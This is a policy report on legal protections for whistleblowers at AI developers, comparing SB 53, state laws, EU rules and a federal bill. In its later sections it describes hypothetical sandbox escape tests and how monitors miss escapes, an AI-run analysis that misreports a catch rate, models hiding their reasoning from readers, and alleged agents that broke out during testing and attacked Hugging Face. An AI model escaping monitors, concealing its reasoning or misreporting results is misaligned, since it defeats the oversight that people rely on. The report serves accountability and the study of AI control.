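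No published estimate appears to exist of whether awards or protection reduce false or misleading data in filings with the NRC or the FDA. The closest evidence is on how often people notice bad data and don't report it. In 2008 Sandra Titus, James Wells and Lawrence Rhoades published a survey of 2,212 scientists with grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The scientists described about 200 incidents of apparent misconduct, such as fabricated results, that they had seen over three years. Someone had reported 58 percent of these to officials at the institution. Titus and her colleagues estimated that all scientists with such grants saw more than 2,300 incidents a year in total, and that about 1,000 of them went unreported. The federal office responsible for such cases was receiving about 24 investigation reports a year from institutions.

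Some of those incidents were probably honest mistakes or misunderstandings, and academic research differs from regulatory filings. But the survey suggests that many insiders know about bad data and that a large minority of what they see never reaches anyone in authority. Scientists told their institutions about roughly 1,350 incidents, but only 24 reached the government, which suggests that much of the information is lost after someone reports it, a problem that a reward would do little to fix.

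The financial studies also include some technical wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales cite Northeast Utilities, the owner of Millstone, as an example of an employee coming across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards, and Schein Pharmaceutical, a drug maker, as an example of a regulator doing so. Shareholders sued after these problems became public and the companies' share prices fell. The sample would not include similar problems at a company without public shareholders, or problems too small to move the share price.

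The FDA could estimate how common false data are in clinical trials, without relying on tips, by also inspecting a modest number of randomly chosen trial sites each year. It already inspects sites every year, but it chooses many of them because they look risky, so the share with false data is a poor guide to the rest. Repeating the random inspections every year would show whether a new reward or protection for drug company staff had changed the rate. The NRC could do something similar with a random sample of the calculations behind its licensees' filings, although each one would take far more expert time.

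## Which laws and channels cover staff at AI developers?

An engineer at a nuclear supplier who doubts a safety calculation can tell the NRC, and federal law forbids her employer from punishing her for it. Engineers at AI developers have no comparable agency to report to and depend mostly on general whistleblower laws, most of which protect people who report lawbreaking.

Many AI safety concerns don't involve a violation of the law. An employee might believe that her company's new model would help an amateur break into a hospital's computer network, and that the company barely tested for this before release. Few laws specify how thoroughly a developer must test for such a danger, so if she warns an official and loses her job, the company can reply that she never reported a violation. For decades, the federal Whistleblower Protection Act has protected government employees who disclose a "substantial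 and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law, but it does not apply to private companies.

Legislators can close the gap by protecting reports of danger, as the federal act does, or by imposing new duties on developers so that more of what worries staff becomes a violation. California has done some of both.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the amount he risked at nearly $2 million. Reporting by the news site Vox that May, rather than action by a court or regulator, led OpenAI to say it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and to release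 former staff from the promise.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

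The next month the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award, and that its non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC. Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding tips, applies to private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI replied that its policies safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not appear to have announced a case over the agreements.

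The complaint shows how poorly existing laws fit the problem. The staff were worried about dangerous AI, but the federal agency with a rule against silencing them was the SEC, which regulates securities. That rule would not protect an employee who told the SEC only that a model was unsafe. She would need some reason to think the company had misled its investors.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any *frontier developer*, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a *large frontier developer* and has more duties.

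A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the United States, these documents are the closest equivalent for AI to a nuclear safety analysis or a drug application.

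*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to manage the risks and disclose their evidence while government bodies check the claims. By contrast, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports the group's argument, since it creates no inspectors and requires no outside audit. California therefore has much less to fall back on when it misses a tip than an agency with resident inspectors does.

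#### Who may report, and what

SB 53 gives special protection to *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no law.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model is likely enough to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

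The engineer worried about the hospital would probably fail this test. Even if the attack could kill 60 patients, an amateur would be directing it, so the model would not be acting without human oversight. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law leaves out any cyberattack that a person directs, however large. The law also leaves out a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents. The institute, a legal research group, worries that staff will keep quiet because nobody can calculate such a risk precisely. The law eases this problem somewhat, since an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger and doesn't have to prove that 51 people would be hurt.

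Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that covers every industry and protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 makes this protection more useful by creating new violations, so any employee can now report that a developer has hidden a critical safety incident, ignored its own framework or published a misleading account of its risks. This is probably the more important change for exposing false evidence, because an engineer doesn't need to belong to a safety team or show that a catastrophe is likely.

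It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the team that studies catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and an employee who is unsure has to guess whether she is covered before she reports.

Contractors have neither kind of protection, although developers often hire them to evaluate models and find weaknesses by attacking them. The person who ran a test may therefore have less protection than an employee who only read a summary of the results. Some long-term contractors could argue in court that they are really employees.

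The threshold also excludes serious concerns unrelated to mass casualties. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A concern about child safety would rarely meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee who raised one would need to connect it to a breach of some law to be protected.

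#### Where a report goes

The law protects a covered employee who reports a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect her if she tells a journalist, so it would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to warn the public. It also does not cover reports of danger to the Office of Emergency Services, the state office that receives the developers' own reports. Staff who report a legal violation, however, can go to any government agency under section 1102.5.

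The attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline, whose staff refer calls to the appropriate agency. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must first consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The clause on sharing reports does not mention the employee's identity. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, which will provide the first official figures on them. The summary might not include reports from other staff.

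California also requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the sender monthly on its investigation. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share a report with anyone accused in it. The NRC sends a worker its conclusions on each of her concerns, while California requires the employer, but not the state, to keep her informed.

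A covered employee may use the internal channel if she acts in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the law if the company punished her.

A covered employee can sue a developer that retaliates, with the same burdens of proof as under the federal nuclear law, and can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must issue the order if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, must consider the chilling effect on the employee's colleagues, and cannot suspend the order during an appeal. Trevor Murray was still in court 13 years after UBS dismissed him, so an early order may help an employee more than the prospect of damages. The state's own penalty for retaliation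 is weak, at no more than $10,000, or 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

#### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks that their models pose, or about how they manage those risks. A large frontier developer must also not mislead people about whether it is following its framework. Neither rule covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

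Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model gives dangerous help in two of twelve trials, and the company publishes a summary of the other ten. Publishing that summary would very likely break the law, as would inventing trials or knowingly using a test that could not detect the danger. But if everyone at the company trusted a faulty test for sensible reasons, the exception would apply. The NRC's accuracy rule, which helped the agency act quickly at Maine Yankee, has no such exception. California's attorney general would probably have to argue about what people at the company believed, so an insider's memos and meeting notes would be more valuable.

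The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that publishes a false safety claim breaks the law but doesn't face this penalty, although the attorney general might be able to use a more general statute.

#### What the amendments removed

Legislators narrowed the bill late in the session to meet opponents' objections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing two days before the end of the session's main business, lists the amendments. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, added the good-faith exception, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and limited several kinds of critical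 safety incident to those that cause actual harm.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published in the *San Francisco Public Press*, that the amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" overstates it, because the law still gives every employee the right to report a misleading statement. The amendments may also have been necessary to pass any law, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill the year before and several business groups still opposed this one. But dropping the audits and the coverage of contractors removed two independent ways of finding out whether a developer's published results were honest.

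The narrower definition of an incident also limits what companies must report. A company must report a loss of control over a model if the loss of control causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the company usually has to report only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, did so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk by doing so.

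In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

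The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. The figures are allegations, and the two incident counts may use different definitions. But many employees could have known about a gap of more than 50 incidents, which no outsider could have counted. Under SB 53, the company probably did not have to report most of these incidents to the state if they hurt nobody. An employee seeking protection for disclosing them would have had a stronger claim if she argued that the company's public statements were misleading.

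### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, already protects the kind of warning that SB 53 leaves out. It covers current and former employees, and many independent contractors, who report a violation of law or an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that the danger can be to a single person. The engineer worried about the hospital would have a good claim in New York. She would usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when she reasonably fears that the company would destroy evidence.

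New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it gives them 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. It has no whistleblower chapter, so staff will rely on section 740. The act will mainly affect them by adding to the violations they can report. In September 2026 the state's attorney general also opened an online portal for reports about AI, which makes it easier to send a tip but doesn't change who has legal protection.

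Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of illegality and that New York is the exception. Illinois is now another exception. Since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell an agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. According to the Carnegie report, Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety framework similar to California's, so workers there can report breaches of that framework as well.

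Connecticut's general laws also protect some speech about conduct that isn't illegal. One statute protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to a public body. Another bars public and private employers from punishing workers for speech on matters of public concern, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work. In a 2015 case about property valuations at a UBS subsidiary, the state's supreme court held that this second protection can cover what employees say as part of their jobs, if it concerns serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety. A safety researcher's internal memo could therefore be protected.

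Where an employee works largely determines which state's law applies, so two colleagues on the same evaluation team, one in San Francisco and one in New York, could send the same warning and have different rights.

### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that lets people with a professional connection to a developer report suspected breaches. They can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous, and use a secure inbox to answer the office's questions.

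Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. An employee who reports that a company has ignored a serious danger can therefore be reporting a breach. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking its duties or for giving the office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

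The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law from retaliation, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of the whistleblower's report. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection of relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in the AI industry. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, but staff can go straight to the authorities. If a worker suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons.

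The directive is also the only one of these laws that explicitly protects some disclosures to the public. A worker who goes public is protected if she has reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The Right to Warn letter requested something close to this.

Each member state applies the directive through its own law, which limits the directive's value to most staff at the leading developers. An employee in California can use the AI Office's tool, but she would have difficulty holding her American employer to a European ban on retaliation. The directive does not require governments to pay awards to whistleblowers.

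### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI violation or an AI security vulnerability, or what they reasonably believe to be one. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

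Courts have interpreted the "substantial and specific" standard in cases about federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages had reduced traffic patrols on a parkway near Washington, and the government dismissed her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the standard depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. In 2011 the board that hears such cases ordered the government to reinstate her. She had warned of a greater chance of car accidents, a danger far short of a catastrophe.

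By this standard, the engineer worried about the hospital would not have to estimate whether more than 50 people might be hurt. Sayidali and colleagues argue that if an employee had foreseen the breakout in the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body, the bill probably would have protected her, while it is unclear whether current law would have. However, the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* to a danger, so an employer could argue that it was already dealing with the problem.

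The bill also protects reports of misleading safety claims less well than reports of dangerous models. It covers violations of federal law, so a violation of SB 53, a state law, would not be enough on its own. An engineer who reported that her company had left bad results out of a published risk summary would have to connect the omission to a danger the company had not addressed or to a federal offense, such as deceiving consumers or investors. California's existing law would often protect her better.

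Under the bill, a worker could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. Unlike Chambers, she could not safely go to a newspaper. The bill also doesn't give any agency the job of investigating her report, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Her report might go to an official with no power over the model, whereas a nuclear worker's allegation goes to an agency that can inspect the plant and restrict its license.

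The bill's remedies are stronger than those in most of the older laws. A worker would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses and her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill would also forbid an employer to discriminate in the terms of "post-employment", which might cover a threat to cancel a former employee's equity.

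The bill allows workers up to six years to sue in court, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. That step follows procedures borrowed from an aviation statute, which has a 90-day deadline that workers who wait could miss. Congress has already doubled the same deadline for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, and the drafters could write a longer one into the bill.

#### The missing award

The bill does not provide for whistleblower awards. Legislators could not simply copy the SEC's formula, because few AI laws impose penalties large enough to fund awards. Under SB 53, the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million. The SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed that amount, so a comparable California program would pay nothing for one violation. Without the threshold, the SEC's maximum share of 30 percent would come to $300,000, much less than the equity that Kokotajlo risked.

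An employee of an AI developer who wants an award has to use one of the older programs. The SEC could pay her if the company misled investors about safety, and the rules against securities fraud also apply to developers that sell shares privately. She could bring a qui tam suit if the company made false claims to get payments from a federal agency. Both programs depend on money that somebody lost or paid, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

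### Congress in December 2026

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They write that the amendment improves on the original by covering contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. A draft of the House's defense bill proposed a narrower measure, a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department, with protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

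In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Congress had not finished the defense bill when December began. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add limits on AI chip exports to it. The whistleblower amendment will become law only if negotiators keep it in the final text. If they drop it and the Senate does not pass the separate bill, both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Grassley and his allies would then have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. The bill's Democratic cosponsors could help, though the new majority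 has many other AI proposals to consider.

The Great American AI Act is much broader. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June as a 269-page discussion draft. It includes whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. If a federal law replaced SB 53's duties without matching them, some conduct that employees can now report as a violation would no longer be one.

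The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put the safety rules for the most powerful models into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was revising that act to override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* likewise describes her November 19 outline as a federal minimum. Under that version, state protections at least as strong as the federal ones should survive. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

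The table compares the main laws and the federal bill as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law | Who may report | What counts | To whom | Remedy | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager or colleague able to investigate | Damages, temporary court order, legal costs | None |
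| California, Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agency, manager or colleague able to investigate | Damages, court order; fine of up to $10,000 for the employer | None |
| New York, Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisor or public body | Job back, back pay, possible punitive damages | None |
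| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Supervisor or government agency | Job back, back pay, limited further damages | None |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Company channel, national authority or AI Office; the public in limited cases | Set by national law; employer must disprove retaliation | None required |
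| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, manager or colleague able to act | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs | None |

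## Could insider reports expose flawed AI safety research?

A developer's safety research includes the tests it runs on its own models, the risk assessments it publishes and the papers its staff write. Suppose a company tests a new model in a *sandbox*, a computing environment with no internet access. A monitoring program reads everything the model does and raises an alarm if the model tries to get out. Staff stage 200 escape attempts, the monitor catches 190 of them, and the company publishes a catch rate of 95 percent.

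### One published figure, four possible flaws

The company might have repeated the test on its next model, found that the monitor caught only 120 of 200 attempts, and left that result out of its published report. An engineer who worked on the second test could name its date and the folder that holds the results. Because her disclosure would contradict a published number, California law would probably protect her for reporting a misleading safety statement. An investigator who obtained the folder could check her claim by counting the attempts the monitor caught.

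The team may have known that the test was invalid, perhaps because the 200 staged attempts were copies of examples that staff had used to train the monitor, so it had in effect been trained on the answers. Real cases are usually less clear. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and prompted them as a user with a question would. Models now work through long tasks with software tools, and along the way may do things that they would never put in a single answer. A developer that still used the old kind of test to show that an agent was harmless would be relying on a method that its own staff had reason to distrust. But the company could reply that every test has limits and that it had judged this one good enough. The NRC's enforcement staff accepted a similar explanation at Maine Yankee.

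An AI system may have written the analysis without anyone checking it. Suppose an AI agent runs the test and counts the results with a script that records a catch whenever a run ends early. In 40 runs the monitor crashed, and the script counted each crash as a catch. The true catch rate is 75 percent, but nobody at the company knows it. An employee can report only that no person looked at the runs. It is unclear whether SB 53's good-faith exception would cover a company that published a number nobody had checked. The employee's protection would depend on what she reasonably believed, so she could have a claim against her employer even if the state lost its case. An investigator could easily find the error by opening the runs.

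Finally, researchers may disagree in good faith about the method. If 60 of the 190 alarms came after the agent had escaped, one researcher might call them failures and put the rate at 65 percent. Her manager might count them as catches because staff could still shut the agent down. She has little to expose if the published report explains how it treats late alarms. If the report doesn't mention them, readers will assume that the monitor stopped 190 escapes, and she would have an omission to report. A regulator could make the company publish both rates, which would help readers more than a ruling on which one is right.

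| Flaw | Would an insider know? | Is there a claim to contradict? | Would the law protect the report? | Could the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed result | Yes | Yes, the published 95 percent | Probably, for employees in California | Yes, with the test records |
| Test known to be invalid | Yes, but the company can call it a judgment | Yes, if the company presents the test as sound | Probably, if she can point to what the team knew | Partly, and only with technical staff |
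| Unchecked AI analysis | Only that nobody checked | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, by opening the runs |
| Honest dispute | Yes | Only if the report hides the choice | Doubtful if the report explains the choice | It can confirm the facts but not settle the argument |

In all of these cases, the company has published a figure. If the research is unpublished, an insider has to find some other public statement that the research undermines.

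### Two precedents at Meta

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), left the company in 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. Her lawyers sent the SEC at least eight complaints that compared internal findings with what the company had told the public and its investors.

One complaint concerned hate speech. Facebook had advertised that its software found well over 90 percent of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. In an internal document, staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true. If users post 1,000 hateful messages and the company removes 40, 38 of which its software found first, then the software found 95 percent of the removed messages, but the company removed only 4 percent of the hate speech. A reader who saw only the first figure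 could wrongly conclude that Facebook removed most hate speech. Facebook replied that the best measure was how often people saw hate speech, which it put at about five in every 10,000 views, down by almost half in nine months.

Other documents described research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owns. One slide from 2019 read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The company answered that the slide referred only to girls who already had such problems, and that some of the findings came from as few as 40 teenagers. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in one study, girls who struggled with them more often said Instagram helped than hurt. Some of these arguments about method are reasonable, but the public could debate them only because Haugen had copied the research.

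The SEC does not appear to have announced any case over her complaints. Publicity had quicker effects, and within weeks of the first newspaper articles, the company paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about the harm to young users.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about child safety in virtual reality. They said the company's lawyers had limited what researchers could ask and record, to prevent the creation of evidence of harm to children. Sattizahn had told the *Washington Post* that a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in Meta's virtual world, and that a manager then ordered the researchers to delete the recording.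 Meta called the claims nonsense and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety, and that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The privacy rule exists and could explain the deletion. Without the recording, outsiders have to weigh Sattizahn's memory against the company's denial. No federal regulator appears to have brought a case based on the testimony, although senators used the hearing to argue for a children's online safety bill.

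An AI developer could do the same. If its lawyers discourage a team from testing the monitor on the newest model, the company will have no bad result to hide. An insider could report the instruction, ideally with the email that contained it, but not what the test would have found.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that staff were not properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by DT Next. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the company could release the models on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company takes such concerns seriously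 and has internal channels for them.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI was meanwhile assuring the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If a court finds that OpenAI gave those assurances, the emails would be the closest AI equivalent so far to the technician's test log in the valve example, since they show what executives had heard. They also concern whether anyone was monitoring the tests, which an inspector could have checked before the attack.

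The emails reached the public through a newspaper. In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had led dozens of members of Congress in an inquiry into security lapses. OpenAI's reply at the end of that month did not mention the employees' warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Casar's office also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for. A member of Congress who knew about the emails could at least have asked for them by date.

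### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had dealt with outside evaluators, who rely on people inside a company to explain its records. None of the three had accused OpenAI of falsifying research.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, conduct a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

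Balesni was working on a related problem. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and safety researchers read these steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Some newer designs may do more of this reasoning in a form that people cannot read, and Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build such models. He said he had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

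On September 1 the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused, and the company began looking for the source. Security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

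#### The two accounts

All three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak says he was told that he had breached trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers write that she had received the access for recruiting work, had asked the company to remove it, and had reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. They say OpenAI gave none of them a written explanation.

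OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. In a later statement, it described "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. It has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not published any details.

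OpenAI's explanation could be true. A company that suspects a leak of its most valuable designs can legitimately investigate, and self-deleting messages destroy evidence that could clear the people who sent them. The blogger thezvi, a critic of the company, accepts that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it found. But OpenAI has named no document that the researchers mishandled, and its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. The timing is weak evidence either way, because either a leak investigation or a wish to be rid of outspoken staff could have led to dismissals in the same week.

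Nobody outside the company has established whether any of the three passed on confidential information, or whether their advocacy played any part in their dismissal. They would clearly satisfy two parts of the NRC's four-part test for retaliation, because OpenAI took action against them and its leaders knew about their advocacy, some of which took place in a company chat channel that included the chief scientist. The two sides dispute the cause of the dismissals. The law also probably doesn't protect everything the researchers did. California's protections do not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, though they might cover warnings to managers about a dangerous model design.

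OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

#### What happened next

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to write clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, was not reassured. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two colleagues argued that a company under voluntary rules shares only what it wants to.

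On October 29 Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to explain by November 13 what the three had shared and with whom. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations and said they would get "deep access", including source code, training data and discussions with its researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may not publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding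 is unfavorable.

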